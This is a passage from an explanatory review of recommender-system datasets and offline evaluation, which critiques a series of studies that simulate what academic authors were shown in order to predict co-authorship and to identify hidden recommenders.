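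*KuaiRand* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment on live feeds. The team chose a pool of 7,583 videos after filtering out adverts and spam. Each time the recommender made a list for one of the selected users, there was a fixed probability that the software would replace a randomly chosen video in the list with a random one from the pool, without the user knowing. Between 22 April and 8 May 2022 the software inserted 1,186,059 videos, or about 43 per user and 156 per video. The log records 12 kinds of response, including clicks, likes and viewing time, and contains about 270 ordinary recommendations for every random one.

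The users were not a random sample, because the team started with more than 200,000 and kept only the 27,285 who had received at least ten random videos. These users probably use the app more than average, since someone who rarely opens it receives few videos. The pool of random videos was also tiny compared with the 32 million videos in the ordinary part of the log.

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *KuaiRec*, aimed for completeness instead. They picked 1,411 users and 3,327 videos such that the users had already seen many of the videos, then had the recommender insert the missing ones into those users' feeds over 15 days. The resulting table has a response for 99.6% of user-video pairs. The gaps exist because some users had blocked certain video creators. The team compared these users and videos with the rest of Kuaishou on six characteristics each, such as age and location, and found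 no significant difference. But these characteristics reveal little about taste, and the team admits that choosing users and videos this way favours popular videos.

With a complete table, researchers can hide some of the data and check what goes wrong. The KuaiRec team did this with eight recommenders that suggest ten videos at a time to a simulated user. Four of them can also ask questions, such as whether the user likes sports videos. The team left between 10% and 90% of the table visible, choosing the visible part at random in one version, favouring widely liked videos in another, and favouring popular videos in a third.

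When each simulated conversation had a single right answer, random hiding did not change the ranking of the eight recommenders. Favouring popular videos made a recommender that always suggests the most popular ones look better than it was, especially when little of the table was visible. When users could like several videos, which the team considers more realistic, even random hiding changed the ranking. Random data therefore remove the old recommender's influence, but a small random sample can still rank the wrong recommender first.

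The team also used the table to test Liang and colleagues' method from the previous section, which estimates exposure and taste together. The method predicted the hidden responses better than a similar one that ignores exposure, especially when the visible part was random or favoured popular videos. But filling the gaps with its predictions only partly corrected the ranking of the eight recommenders.

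*On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems* (2026) checks other ways of testing recommenders against KuaiRec's table, which it treats as the truth. No such table exists for films, so it instead uses the judgements of 51 active MovieLens users, who said how interested they were in films suggested by several algorithms. This costs far less than changing people's feeds, but it records only what people say they would watch.

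### Bigger logs, and logs of what was left out

*RecFlow* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) includes a sample of the videos that Kuaishou's recommender dropped at each stage of choosing what to show. For each request, the system cuts about 8,000 videos to 3,000, 500, 120, 10 and finally 6. The dataset covers 42,472 users over 37 days in early 2024, and nearly 89% of its videos were never shown to any of them. It comes closer to an inventory than other public logs do. Researchers can use it to see what a slightly different ranking would have shown, but not how the user would have responded.

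RecFlow also shows the gap between the videos delivered to users and the videos shown to them. Kuaishou shows one video at a time, and a user can leave before reaching the sixth, so Li and colleagues mark the videos that were shown. The log has 38.2 million marked videos from 9.4 million requests. If every request delivered six videos, users reached about four of them on average.

Two much larger datasets have appeared since. *Yambda-5B* (Ploshkin, Baikalov and colleagues, 2025) contains 4.79 billion events from a million users of Yandex's music service over 11 months. Each event has a flag that shows whether the user found the track independently or through a recommendation. Recommendations account for 48.7% of listens. The paper's figures imply that users liked about 1.7 of every 100 recommended plays, against 2.2 of every 100 they found themselves. The log doesn't include tracks that users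 saw but did not play. The flag also describes only how the user reached that particular play, so if the recommender introduces a song on Monday and the user searches for it on Friday, the second play is marked as found independently.

Poslavsky, Dorn and colleagues (2026), in *VK-LSVD*, released six months of data from the short-video service of VK, a Russian social network. The dataset covers 10 million users and almost 20 million videos in 40.8 billion rows, each for one video shown to one user. If someone saw the same video several times, the log adds up the viewing time but otherwise keeps only the first showing, so researchers cannot use it to study how people react to repeated showings. The team does not describe any part of the data in which videos were shown at random.

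Overlooking an item is a common reason for inaction on a film site, but users can hardly overlook a video in a feed that plays one at a time. They still rarely give explicit opinions. VK's data has one "like" for every 35 videos shown and one "dislike" for every 3,400. Researchers therefore have to decide how much viewing counts as interest, and they disagree. The KuaiRec team counts a video as liked only if the user watched for more than twice its length. A simple recommender that Poslavsky and colleagues tested on VK's data counts anything over ten seconds. For music, Ploshkin and colleagues use half the track. A user who watches a one-minute video once from start to finish counts as interested under the ten-second rule but not under KuaiRec's.

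### How old data can pick the wrong recommender

Companies and academics usually compare new recommenders by hiding some past interactions, training each model on the rest, and checking which one ranks the hidden items highest. Jadidinejad, Macdonald and Ounis (2020), in *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems*, argue that this can favour the wrong model, because the hidden interactions also reflect the recommender that was running at the time.

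In Simpson's paradox, a trend that holds within separate groups reverses when the groups are combined. The paper illustrates this with a study of two treatments for kidney stones, with 350 patients each. Treatment A succeeded less often than treatment B overall (78% against 83%), but more often for both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). Doctors had given A mostly to patients with large stones, which are harder to treat. With the same mix of stone sizes for both treatments, the rates would have been about 83% for A and 78% for B.

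Jadidinejad and colleagues argue that in recommendation, the old recommender has the same role as the doctors. They used the number of ratings each item had to split the test data into items the old system probably showed often and items it probably showed less often. The table gives their results on Yahoo's songs for model A, which learns to rank one song above another, and model B, which learns to predict ratings. Higher scores are better.

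| Test data | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden part of the ordinary ratings | 0.270 | 0.266 |
| The 995 less-rated songs (92% of those ratings) | 0.218 | 0.250 |
| The five most-rated songs (8%) | 0.622 | 0.330 |
| Randomly chosen songs | 0.169 | 0.172 |

The standard test ranks model A above model B because of five songs out of 1,000. On the randomly chosen songs, model B is slightly but significantly better. A few items also decided the ranking on MovieLens, where four films out of 3,449 put one model ahead of another that did better on 99% of the ratings. The study had no random ratings for MovieLens, so the researchers could not check which model users would have preferred.

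This is weaker than the kidney stone case, where treatment A did better in both groups but worse overall. Here each model does better in one group, and which is better overall depends on how much weight a handful of popular items deserves. The random songs settle that question with separate evidence.

Jadidinejad and colleagues then ranked 104 models on the ordinary data and on the random data. The rank correlations they report mean that the two tests put about 81% of pairs of models in the same order for Yahoo's songs and about 60% for the coat ratings, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

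Their remedy is to score each group separately and average the scores, weighted by each group's share of the ratings. This raised agreement to about 86% for songs and 64% for coats. Inverse propensity weighting (82% and 61%) was not statistically significantly better than the standard test, perhaps because the estimated propensities were poor. Leaving out the few most-rated items worked as well as the remedy for songs (86%) and much better for coats (75%). The remedy made almost no difference on Yahoo when the score counted only the top ten songs, which is closer to what a listener would see.

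The paper attributes all of this to the old recommender, but its data don't isolate the recommender's effect. The propensity estimates depend only on how many ratings an item has, and some items have many ratings because people like them or heard about them elsewhere. In the coat data, the shoppers chose which 24 coats to rate. The study is good evidence that testing models on ordinary data can lead people to pick the wrong one, but weaker evidence about how much of the problem comes from recommenders.

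### Training on showings that never happened

Huang and colleagues, in the previous section, invented showings and had no record to check them against. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Sequential Recommenders through Counterfactual Augmentation of System Exposure*, had a better test available, because they used KuaiRand. Their method, CaseRec, trains on everything a user was shown, with a label for whether the user clicked. It then adds invented histories:

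1. Train a user model on the real log to predict whether a person will click on an item, given what they have seen and done so far.
2. Take a real history and replace an item with a different one.
3. Ask the user model whether the person would have clicked, and add its answer to the history.
4. Repeat for ten items, and train the recommender on the real and invented histories together.

CaseRec has two ways of choosing the replacements. The "random" version picks any item. The "self-improving" version starts with an item similar to the original and then lets the current recommender choose what comes next.

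The gains on ordinary data were large. On KuaiRand's normal recommendations, the share of held-back clicks that appeared in the top ten was 0.110 for the best rival method, 0.200 for the random version and 0.231 for the self-improving one. On Tenrec, a set of video recommendations, the shares were 0.110, 0.142 and 0.162.

A model can still score better on these tests by agreeing with the old recommender. To avoid this, the researchers trained every method on KuaiRand's ordinary data and tested it on the randomly inserted videos. The best rival placed 0.28% of these videos in its top ten, while CaseRec placed 1.39% with random replacements and 1.33% with self-improving ones. That is about five times the best rival's result, but CaseRec still misses almost 99% of the videos. If the models were ranking the whole pool of 7,583 videos, guessing would score about 0.13%, and CaseRec would be about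 ten times better than guessing. The random version's small lead makes sense because the self-improving version stays closer to what the old recommender tended to show.

It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the invented showings, because most of the rival methods learned only from clicks, while CaseRec also learned from the items users ignored. The invented histories do help on Tenrec, where removing them made CaseRec worse. Performance rose and then fell as the researchers increased the amount of invented data from a fifth of the real data to ten times as much. The fall was probably due to the user model's accumulated mistakes. That model had learned from people's responses to what the old recommender chose, so its predictions about very different items are guesses.

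### Where the records run out

Few companies have released this kind of data. Five of the ten earlier datasets that Poslavsky and colleagues compare come from Kuaishou, and the public datasets that Pérez Maurera and colleagues list come mainly from shops, advertisers, and news and video services. People choose a video in a second but take months to choose a job or a research partner, so findings about one kind of choice may not apply to the other.

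The random parts are also short. KuaiRand's covers just over two weeks, and each random video appeared in an otherwise personalised feed. The data show how someone reacts to one unexpected video, but not what that person would come to like after a year with a different recommender, which is what matters for feedback loops and filter bubbles.

Even a detailed log may not show what people saw. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) audits a news app using records from January to June 2026. The recommendation log covers only some of what appeared in the app and does not show whether a recommendation came before or after a click on the same day. If a user clicked on an article at breakfast and the recommender listed it at lunch, the log would look the same as if the recommendation had led to the click. Only authorised staff had access to the raw data, so outsiders cannot check further.

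None of the public datasets surveyed by Pérez Maurera et al. records which papers or colleagues a scholarly service showed its users, so anyone studying what academics were shown has to reconstruct it from their publications.

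## Simulating what academic authors could have been shown

Guidotti and colleagues attempted such a reconstruction in their paper on academic networks, presented at a workshop in October 2024. They simulated which papers and people a recommender might have shown each academic, added these to the publication record, and trained a model to predict who that academic would write with next. The model was right about 89% of the time with the simulated exposure and about 79% of the time without it.

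They conclude that simulating recommenders in this way helps explain how users behave. That conclusion depends on how they simulated exposure, which they did using what each academic published in the following year.

### Academics in place of social media users

Guidotti and colleagues say in their 2025 follow-up, *Why am I seeing this?*, that most public datasets from Facebook, Twitter and Twitch are out of date or limited in scope. Publishers update the large academic datasets regularly, and a publication network somewhat resembles a social network, since academics form ties and respond to each other's work. In *Introducing a Novel Framework for Recognizing Social Media Recommenders Under Absent Recommendations*, Guidotti, Donabauer and colleagues (2026) concede that it is not a typical social media graph but argue that it has many of the same patterns, including dense connections, influence,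 and something resembling exposure to recommendations.

The data come from version 14 of the DBLP citation network, which the academic search service AMiner released in 2023. The network merges several sources, including DBLP, a computer science bibliography. It contains 5,259,858 papers and 36,630,661 citations, or about seven citations per paper. It records each paper's authors, venue and topics, but not which papers the authors were shown.

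Those missing showings could have come from many places. *Authenticity and exclusion* (2024) notes that researchers use social media to share work and form collaborations. *Trespassing the gates of research* (2021), a study of the academic network ResearchGate, describes the site's recommender as so opaque that outsiders can't easily tell what influences which papers researchers read there.

Developers of paper recommenders often have to work from publications too. *Recent Advances and Trends in Research Paper Recommender Systems* (Pinedo, Larrañaga and Arruarte, 2025) reviews 63 such systems, about a quarter of which treat academic authors as their users. The systems for authors infer interests mainly from citations, whereas those for other users rely on records such as browsing history or tags.

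The comparison with social media is also imperfect, partly because writing a paper together takes at least two people, while liking a post takes one. Papers often report work that began in an earlier year, so many pairs who first publish together next year are already working together this year. Anything a recommender shows them now comes too late to have brought them together.

A few large teams may also have a disproportionate effect on the results of Guidotti and colleagues, who count pairs of co-authors and do not mention adjusting for team size. *Relational hyperevent models for the coevolution of coauthoring and citation networks* (2023) uses the journal articles in the same dataset, about 1.4 million papers by 1.29 million authors. These articles have 2.8 authors on average. The largest has 134 authors and therefore 8,911 pairs, compared with three pairs for an article with three authors.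 A grant or a shared laboratory is a likelier explanation for the pairs in large teams than a recommender.

### The yearly graph and the yes/no question

For each year y, Guidotti and colleagues build a graph, which is a set of points (nodes) joined by links (edges). The graph for a year contains everything in the dataset up to and including that year. Its nodes are authors, papers and topics, and it has three kinds of edge:

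- an author writes a paper
- a paper deals with a topic
- a paper cites another paper

The graph does not include venues, although two people who publish at the same conference have an obvious chance to meet. An author's history in the graph consists of their papers, their co-authors and the topics they have worked on.

The model gets very little information about each node. It gets a paper's year of publication, but not its title or abstract. Authors and topics start out as lists of random numbers, which the model adjusts during training. Almost everything it can learn about an author therefore comes from the edges around them.

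The model receives a pair of authors who have not yet written together and predicts whether they will do so next year, a task called link prediction. For every pair that does (a true link), Guidotti and colleagues include one pair that doesn't (a false link), so random guessing is right half the time.

The model is a graph neural network with two layers. In each layer, every node combines its own numbers with those of its neighbours. After the first layer, an author's numbers reflect the papers they wrote, and after the second they also reflect the topics, references and co-authors of those papers. A smaller network then takes the numbers for the two authors and outputs yes or no.

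Guidotti and colleagues tried two designs for the layers. GraphSAGE combines the neighbours' numbers by a fixed rule (maximum, mean, minimum or sum). The Heterogeneous Graph Transformer (HGT) learns how much weight to give each neighbour.

### Building an infosphere backwards

An infosphere is the simulated set of papers, topics and people that an author might have come across through a recommender. The idea is similar to an impression, but nobody recorded what authors were shown. Guidotti and colleagues do not know which recommenders academics used or how these worked, so they start from what each author did next and look for ways a recommender could have led them to it.

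Suppose Ana and Ben have never written a paper together. In the 2019 graph, Ana has written paper 1 and Ben has written paper 3. Both papers cite paper 2, a well-known paper by someone else. Paper 5 also cites paper 2, but neither Ana nor Ben has cited paper 5. In 2020 they publish paper 4 together, and it cites paper 5.

Ana's infosphere for 2019 takes shape as follows, if the search can follow a citation in either direction:

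1. List what is in Ana's history in 2020, including paper 4 and the information attached to it. Paper 4 is not in the 2019 graph, but Ben and paper 5 are, and they serve as targets.
2. Search outwards from Ana and from each target at the same time, one edge per round. In the first round the search reaches paper 1 from Ana and paper 3 from Ben. In the second round it reaches paper 2 from both sides.
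3. When two searches meet, record the path. Here it runs from Ana to paper 1, paper 2, paper 3 and Ben. It has four edges, and no shorter route exists. A similar search finds a path from Ana to paper 5 by way of papers 1 and 2.
4. Merge the paths wherever they share nodes. The result is Ana's seedgraph, which contains Ana, Ben and papers 1, 2, 3 and 5.

Searching from both ends takes much less work in a network with millions of papers, because the number of reachable nodes grows very quickly with each step.

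Guidotti and colleagues describe the infosphere as including information the author has definitely encountered. This is true of the end of the path, since Ana must have come across Ben to write with him, but it may not be true of the rest. The path is the shortest route through the published record, and there is no evidence that Ana followed it. She may have met Ben at a summer school and never seen paper 3.

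A seedgraph on its own contains only routes that led somewhere. A real feed also contains plenty of things that people ignore, so the researchers add side branches. They call the nodes of the seedgraph orange, the nodes they add green and all other nodes white. Four settings control the additions:

- p1 is the probability of following an orange path. A higher value extends the original infosphere.
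- p2 is the probability of following a green path. A higher value produces branches that look more like seedgraph paths.
- p3 is the probability of returning to the author. A higher value keeps the added nodes close to the author.
- f is the number of new nodes for each path in the seedgraph, which can be 2, 4 or 6.

With f = 2, a walk from Ana might follow the orange path to paper 2, leave it for paper 6, which also cites paper 2, and then reach Dev, who wrote paper 6. Ana's infosphere now contains Dev, although she and Dev never write together. If p3 were high, the walk would tend to return to Ana and add something nearer to her, such as another paper that paper 1 cites.

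In one of the tested settings, each of the three probabilities is 0.5, so they sum to more than 1 and cannot be the probabilities of alternatives in a single choice. They must apply to separate decisions, but the paper does not explain the order of those decisions in the walk.

Finally, the researchers add the infosphere to the graph as extra edges and train the model on the enlarged graph. If a new edge joins Ana to paper 3, she is two steps from Ben instead of four, and information travels at most two steps in a two-layer network.

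For comparison, Guidotti and colleagues also built two kinds of infosphere without using data from the following year. One contains the most popular papers of the year and is the same for every author. The other contains the most popular papers within the topics the author has used most.

### What the results table contains

The table compares the accuracy of five models with and without an infosphere. "Trial 0" and "trial 5" are two versions of the infosphere that the researchers built from the following year. The last column gives each model's best result with any of the popular-paper infospheres.

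| Model | No infosphere | Trial 0 | Trial 5 | Best with popular papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphSAGE, maximum | 0.788 | 0.892 | 0.889 | 0.754 |
| GraphSAGE, mean | 0.780 | 0.892 | 0.891 | 0.772 |
| GraphSAGE, minimum | 0.796 | 0.893 | 0.890 | 0.793 |
| GraphSAGE, sum | 0.802 | 0.886 | 0.888 | 0.753 |
| HGT | 0.798 | 0.893 | not reported | 0.787 |

The trial 0 infosphere raised accuracy by 8 to 11 percentage points in every model, roughly halving the number of mistakes. The choice of model made little difference.

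Guidotti and colleagues ran 34 tests with infospheres made of popular papers, and in every one the model did worse than the same model with no infosphere. Scores ranged from 0.501, which is no better than guessing, to 0.793. The researchers blame noise from less relevant papers. The version without topics could not have helped in any case, because it gives every author edges to the same ten papers, and those edges cannot show which authors are likely to work together. That version is a weak stand-in for a recommender, since the recommenders that people worry about are personalised.

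The table has four pairs of rows with identical labels but different scores, such as 0.649 and 0.704 for GraphSAGE with the sum rule and 50 popular papers. If the labels are right, repeating a run can change the score by more than five points. The gain from the infosphere is too large and too consistent to be explained by this variation, but small differences between the infosphere runs mean very little.

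The researchers also removed random portions of the trial 0 infosphere, using the sum rule. Accuracy was 0.886 with all edges, 0.888 after they dropped 10% of them, 0.881 after 25%, 0.883 after 50%, 0.862 after 75%, 0.834 after 90% and 0.789 after 100%. Using half of the edges was therefore almost as accurate as using all of them, and using a tenth still gave nearly half of the gain over using none.

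Guidotti and colleagues also conclude that the infosphere helps most in predicting new links, those not in an author's history. This is plausible, but the published results do not include separate figures for new and repeat collaborators.

### What was "random" about trial 0

Trial 0 has the best results in most rows of the table, but the paper does not make clear what trial 0 was. The list of settings labels it "Random Infosphere" and gives no values for p1, p2, p3 or f. The discussion of the results, however, says that accuracy was highest in setups "without seedgraph expansions", which would describe trial 0 only if it was a plain seedgraph.

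Trial 0 cannot have used an infosphere of randomly chosen papers. Edges to random papers would carry no information about an author's future, and even edges to popular papers in the author's own topics made the predictions worse. Trial 0 must therefore contain the seedgraph, either alone, as the discussion implies, or with branches added at random, without the three probabilities. The second possibility would explain the label.

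If trial 0 is the seedgraph alone, comparing it with trial 5 shows the effect of adding noise. If trial 0 already includes random branches, the table has no noise-free result, and the comparison is between two kinds of noise.

### How much noise, and what it is for

Suppose first that there is no noise. Ben is then the only person in Ana's infosphere in the example, and she goes on to write with him. A model trained on many such cases will learn to look for a direct path, and that being shown someone nearly always leads to a joint paper. It would be of little use for studying real recommenders, which show people many things they don't act on. Given a recommender that shows Ana 50 strangers, it might predict dozens of new collaborations.

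If the noise is very large, the infosphere contains so many irrelevant people that a person's presence in it barely helps predict what Ana will do. The model would learn to ignore exposure and rely on her history, so it would predict the same behaviour whatever the recommender did. The useful amount of noise is somewhere in between.

Guidotti and colleagues argue for keeping the infosphere minimal, because the model of authors should be more general if the infosphere includes fewer assumptions about how a particular recommender works. Researchers could then combine that model with recommenders that have different goals, since the user and the recommender are modeled separately.

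The amount of noise is an important assumption. In the Ana example, with f = 2, her infosphere contains two people, Ben and Dev. She writes with one of them, so the apparent chance of a collaboration after exposure is 50%. If f = 6 adds three people like Dev instead of one, the chance is 25%. As with the 18 clicks, the data cannot show which value of f is right.

The results show only that the noise made little difference to accuracy. Across the four GraphSAGE models, average accuracy was 0.891 for trial 0 and 0.890 for trial 5. Trial 5 uses p1 = 0.25, p2 = 0.75 and p3 = 0.25, so its walks tend to leave the seedgraph, continue along the new branches and seldom return to the author. The table leaves out trials 2 to 4 because their results were similar. All the listed settings use f = 2, and the paper has no results for f = 4 or 6, so it does not show how much noise would obscure the signal.

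The noise probably had so little effect because the test rarely included pairs like Ana and Dev. Dev can lower the model's score only if the model is tested on whether Ana will write with Dev. Guidotti and colleagues do not describe how they pick the false links, but *Evaluating Graph Neural Networks for Link Prediction* (2023) says the usual practice is to pick them at random from the whole network. If they did the same, with more than a million authors to choose from, a random pick for Ana would almost never be Dev. The model could then treat everyone in an infosphere as a future co-author and lose hardly any points.

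The paper also doesn't test whether the model is general, though generality was the purpose of the minimal infosphere. Such a test would train the model with one kind of exposure and test it with another, ideally using records of what a real recommender showed. Removing edges comes closest, and it shows that the model still works with a thinner version of the same infosphere. The researchers nevertheless kept trial 5's settings in later work. Guidotti, Donabauer and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Recognizing Social Media Recommenders Under Absent Recommendations*, describe the added branches as noise that makes the infosphere more realistic, and call the method "hindsight".

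### The answer inside the question

The hindsight infosphere for 2019 comes from what authors published in 2020, and the model predicts who publishes together in 2020. The gain in accuracy may therefore have nothing to do with exposure and instead come from data leakage, which is the use of information that would not be available at the time of the prediction.

In the example, the leak is that Ana's infosphere contains a path to Ben because she is going to write with him, but no path to a randomly chosen stranger. A model that predicts a collaboration whenever the infosphere links two authors would do very well without learning anything about how academics choose their collaborators.

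The researchers may have excluded future co-authors from the search, although the paper does not mention this, and it counts co-authors as part of an author's history. Even that would not stop the leak, because Ana and Ben both acquire all of Paper 4's references and topics in 2020. Paper 5 is therefore a target in both searches, and both infospheres contain a path to it. Two authors who suddenly turn towards the same little-known papers in the same year are very likely to have written something together.

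We can imagine an academic world with no recommenders, where people meet only at conferences and in corridors, and Ana and Ben still publish together in 2020. The search would still find a shortest path between them in the 2019 graph, because it finds one between any two authors whose work is connected. Their infospheres would be the same, and the model's accuracy would rise by the same amount. The rise in accuracy therefore cannot be evidence that recommenders influence behaviour.

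The results with missing edges fit this explanation, though they do not prove it. If each true pair has five edges, any one of which is enough to reveal it, then at least one survives in 97% of cases when half of all edges are dropped at random, in 76% when 75% are dropped, and in 41% when 90% are dropped. At those three levels, the model kept 97%, 75% and 46% of the gain. But five is the number that fits best, and real exposure through several routes could produce a similar curve.

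The popular-paper infospheres are a weak control for leakage because they differ from the hindsight version in two ways. They use no information from the future, and they also imitate a personalised recommender poorly. Either difference could explain why they produced no gain.

Better evidence comes from the 2025 follow-up, in which Guidotti and colleagues generated artificial co-authorships using recommenders they had chosen, so they knew what each simulated author had been shown. They then trained models with various infospheres on these data. In some cases, the model with the hindsight infosphere did better than the model with the infosphere of the recommender that had produced the data. That would be hard if the hindsight infosphere only estimated exposure, but it is possible if it also contains information about the outcome.

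Leakage is common in research on recommenders, and it is usually accidental. *A Critical Study on Data Leakage in Recommender System Offline Evaluation* (2020) examines the ordinary case, in which researchers split their data without regard to dates, so a model trains on some events that happened after the ones it has to predict. These models recommended items that did not yet exist at the time. The leakage affected accuracy unpredictably and changed which models performed best. Guidotti and colleagues' design, by contrast, relies mainly on information from the future.

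### An easier test than it looks

The false links also make all the accuracy figures, with or without an infosphere, look better than they would in practice, because most pairs of academics have nothing in common. If the false partner for a computer vision researcher is someone who works on payroll databases, the link is easy to reject.

Several studies have found that this problem is general in link prediction. *Towards Better Evaluation for Dynamic Link Prediction* (2022) notes that leading methods had near-perfect scores on the standard datasets, where researchers choose false links at random from almost all possible pairs. It proposes harder false links, such as pairs that were linked in the past but are not linked at the time being tested. *New Perspectives on the Evaluation of Link Prediction Algorithms for Dynamic Graphs* (2023) found that some kinds of false links are so easy to spot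 that even simple rules score very highly. For co-authors, such a rule might predict a link between any two people who share a former co-author. Guidotti and colleagues do not report how well this rule would do, so it is hard to judge whether 79% is a good starting point.

Using equal numbers of true and false links also makes the task easier. *Evaluating Link Prediction Methods* (2015) found that this greatly reduced the difficulty of a competition on the data science site Kaggle, which kept the two roughly in balance among people at similar distances in the network.

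A rough calculation shows how much the balance matters. Suppose Ana has 1,000 possible new partners and will write with two of them. A model that is right 89% of the time, both for pairs who will write together and for pairs who won't, will correctly predict 1.8 of the two partnerships on average, but it will also wrongly predict about 110 others. Only about one in 63 of its positive predictions will be correct. At 79% accuracy, the figure is about one in 134. The infosphere roughly doubles the share of positive predictions that are correct, but neither model comes close to identifying Ana's next co-author. The calculation also assumes that the other 998 are as easy to rule out as random strangers. Many of the people Ana might work with are in her own field, and the model would probably make more mistakes about them.

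### Why build it from the future

Guidotti and colleagues wanted a user model that they could combine with different recommenders, and to train one they needed some account of what each author had been shown. This helps explain why they used future data, since they were not trying to forecast collaborations.

One practical reason they give for using an infosphere is that academics can work on any topic with anyone, so a model of their behaviour would otherwise have to consider an enormous number of possible interactions. An infosphere cuts these down to a small set of relevant ones. It also lets the model consider papers and people far from the author's own neighbourhood in the graph, where a recommender can make the most difference.

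The 2025 follow-up adds a reason that has to do with the hidden recommender. In principle, the researchers could list every recommender that academics might have used, simulate what each would have shown to Ana and Ben, and average the results:

P(Ana and Ben write together) = sum over recommenders R of P(R) × P(they write together, given what R would show them)

Ideally, the researchers would treat every plausible recommender as equally likely, so that the model didn't depend on a guess about which one was really at work. But there are far too many possible algorithms and settings to simulate each one for every author. Instead, they use the hindsight infosphere, which needs only one simulation per author and lets them control the noise. They argue that it also makes the model less dependent on the recommender that shaped the data.

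This last claim is doubtful. An average over many recommenders would include many people whom Ana was shown but never worked with, while the hindsight infosphere contains the people she did work with, plus any noise the researchers add. The hidden recommender also influences the hindsight infosphere. If a scholarly search service had kept showing Ana Dev's papers in 2019, she might have written with Dev in 2020, and her infosphere would then lead to Dev.

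In the follow-up, the researchers acknowledge that the hindsight infosphere, which they call "predictive" there, cannot serve as a real recommender because it uses information that would not be available. For example, a service recommending collaborators to Ana in 2019 could not look up whom she wrote with in 2020. The researchers make this point to explain why the hindsight model sometimes beat the model with the correct recommender, but it applies equally to the 2024 results, where the rise from 79% to 89% depends on the same unavailable information.

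A few changes to the original experiment could separate exposure from leakage. The researchers could build each infosphere only from data up to the current year, using a personalised recommender instead of a list of popular papers. Before searching for paths, they could remove everything connected with a pair's joint paper, so that neither Ben nor paper 5 would be a target. They could also choose the false partners from the people in each author's infosphere, so that the model has to tell Ben from Dev. If most of the ten points remained after these changes, exposure would be a much better explanation for them, although it would still be simulated rather than recorded.

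## Working out a hidden recommender from behaviour

The 2024 experiment judged a simulated feed by how much it helped a model predict co-authors. In an April 2025 preprint, Guidotti and colleagues use the same measure to try to identify a hidden recommender. They simulate what several recommenders would have shown each author, train a separate user model on each set of simulated feeds, and infer that the recommender whose model predicts best is probably the one that was used. In a three-page paper presented at the AAMAS conference in May 2026, they call this task "Social Media Recommenders Recognition under Absent Recommendations" and give the first figures. If the method worked on real platforms, outsiders could identify a platform's recommender from public posts and replies, without the company's help.

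### One user model for each candidate

The method has three steps:

1. Choose some candidate recommenders, and obtain a record of who interacted with whom.
2. For each candidate, simulate every user's infosphere and train a new user model on the record and the infospheres together.
3. Test each model on pairs of users that it did not see in training, and pick the candidate whose model has the lowest loss.

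The loss measures how badly a model predicted what happened:

L(R) = − sum over all test pairs of log P(y | x, R)

R is the candidate recommender, x is a pair of authors with their histories, and y is whether they wrote together. P is the probability that the user model trained under R gave to that outcome. Each pair adds almost nothing to the loss when P is near 1, and much more as P falls toward 0.

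Suppose recommender A would have shown Ana papers by Ben in 2019, and recommender B would have shown her papers by Dev. Ana goes on to write with Ben and not with Dev. The model trained under A gave Ben a 60% chance and Dev 10%, so the probability of the actual outcome was 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, a loss of 0.62. The model trained under B gave Ben 10% and Dev 60%, so the probability was 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, a loss of 3.22. The outcome was 13.5 times as likely under A, so someone who had thought A and B equally plausible should now favour A by 13.5 to 1, provided both user models describe Ana correctly.

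That proviso matters because the loss always measures a recommender and a user model together. In practice, B's model would learn during training to ignore the feed and rely on the authors' histories, because authors rarely write with the people B shows them. A wrong candidate therefore tends to do about as well as no feed at all. The method works only if the right candidate does clearly better than that and the other candidates don't help for some unrelated reason.

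### The recommender-neutral user model

Testing the method requires data from a known recommender. Guidotti and colleagues note that few datasets include both many real interactions and the algorithm behind the feed, so they simulate academics and choose the recommender themselves. They train the simulated academics on the real publication record to avoid the crude, identical users of many earlier simulations.

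But whatever recommenders real academics used have already influenced that record. A model trained on it might carry the influence of a scholarly search service into a simulation that is supposed to contain only, say, a list of popular papers. The researchers therefore want a recommender-neutral user model, one that depends as little as possible on the hidden recommender. Ideally it would average over all plausible recommenders, as described earlier. The 2026 paper writes this average in full:

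P(y | s) = ∫ P(R) [ ∫ P(y | s, r) P(r | R, s) dr ] dR

Here s stands for the two authors' histories and r for their two infospheres. One recommender R might have produced many different pairs of infospheres, so the inner integral averages the chance of a joint paper over all of them. The outer integral averages over the possible recommenders, which statisticians call marginalising over R. Training then adjusts the user model, P(y | s, r), until the averaged predictions fit what authors did.

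If a researcher thinks it equally likely that the recommender showed the post with 18 clicks to 90 of the 100 people or to 20, the average propensity is 0.55, and the estimated liking is 0.18 ÷ 0.55, or about 0.33. But the true liking is 0.2 if 90 people saw the post and 0.9 if 20 did, so 0.33 is wrong either way. Adding a third, equally likely recommender that showed the post to 40 people changes the estimate to 0.36. A model trained this way is neutral among the recommenders on the list, but its estimates depend on the list and may not match people's real tastes.

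Marginalising also takes a lot of computation. Ten algorithms with ten settings each make 100 recommenders, so a million authors would need 100 million simulated infospheres. A recommender with any randomness would need several simulations per author. The researchers therefore use the hindsight infosphere instead.

The objection that the hindsight infosphere leaks the answer applies here too. The user model learns from feeds in which a person's appearance was often followed by a joint paper with them, so simulated academics based on it will probably act on recommendations much more readily than real ones do. A recommender is easier to work out from the behaviour of people who usually follow it, so a method that works on these simulated academics may fail on real ones.

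### Creating co-authorships under a known recommender

To create a dataset, the researchers pick a recommender, build its infosphere for each author, and use a trained model to estimate how likely each pair is to write together. They then set the number of co-authors for each simulated academic. In 2025 they trained a model to predict this number, but it relied heavily on the real counts, and they used the real counts directly where its predictions were poor. The 2026 version starts from the real counts for 2020. It also makes the links mutual, so that if Ben is Ana's co-author then Ana is Ben's. To save computing time, the simulation includes only authors who really published in 2020.

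The 2026 paper lists three ways of choosing co-authors. One draws them at random, and the other two sort possible partners by probability. The published results use sorting, with numerical descriptions of the authors that are specific to the chosen recommender.

Sorting seems to take most of the chance out of the simulated choices. If Ana had three co-authors in 2020, the simulated Ana gets roughly the three people with the highest probabilities, as far as the mutual links allow. Someone ranked tenth with a 30% chance would join her 30% of the time under a random draw, but almost never under sorting. Real collaborations depend on grants, visits and accidents, so they are harder to predict.

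The researchers then treat the recommender they used as unknown. For each candidate recommender, they train a new HGT, one of the two network designs from the 2024 study. They split the data into five parts and train five times, testing on a different part each time.

### When the hidden recommender is LightGCN

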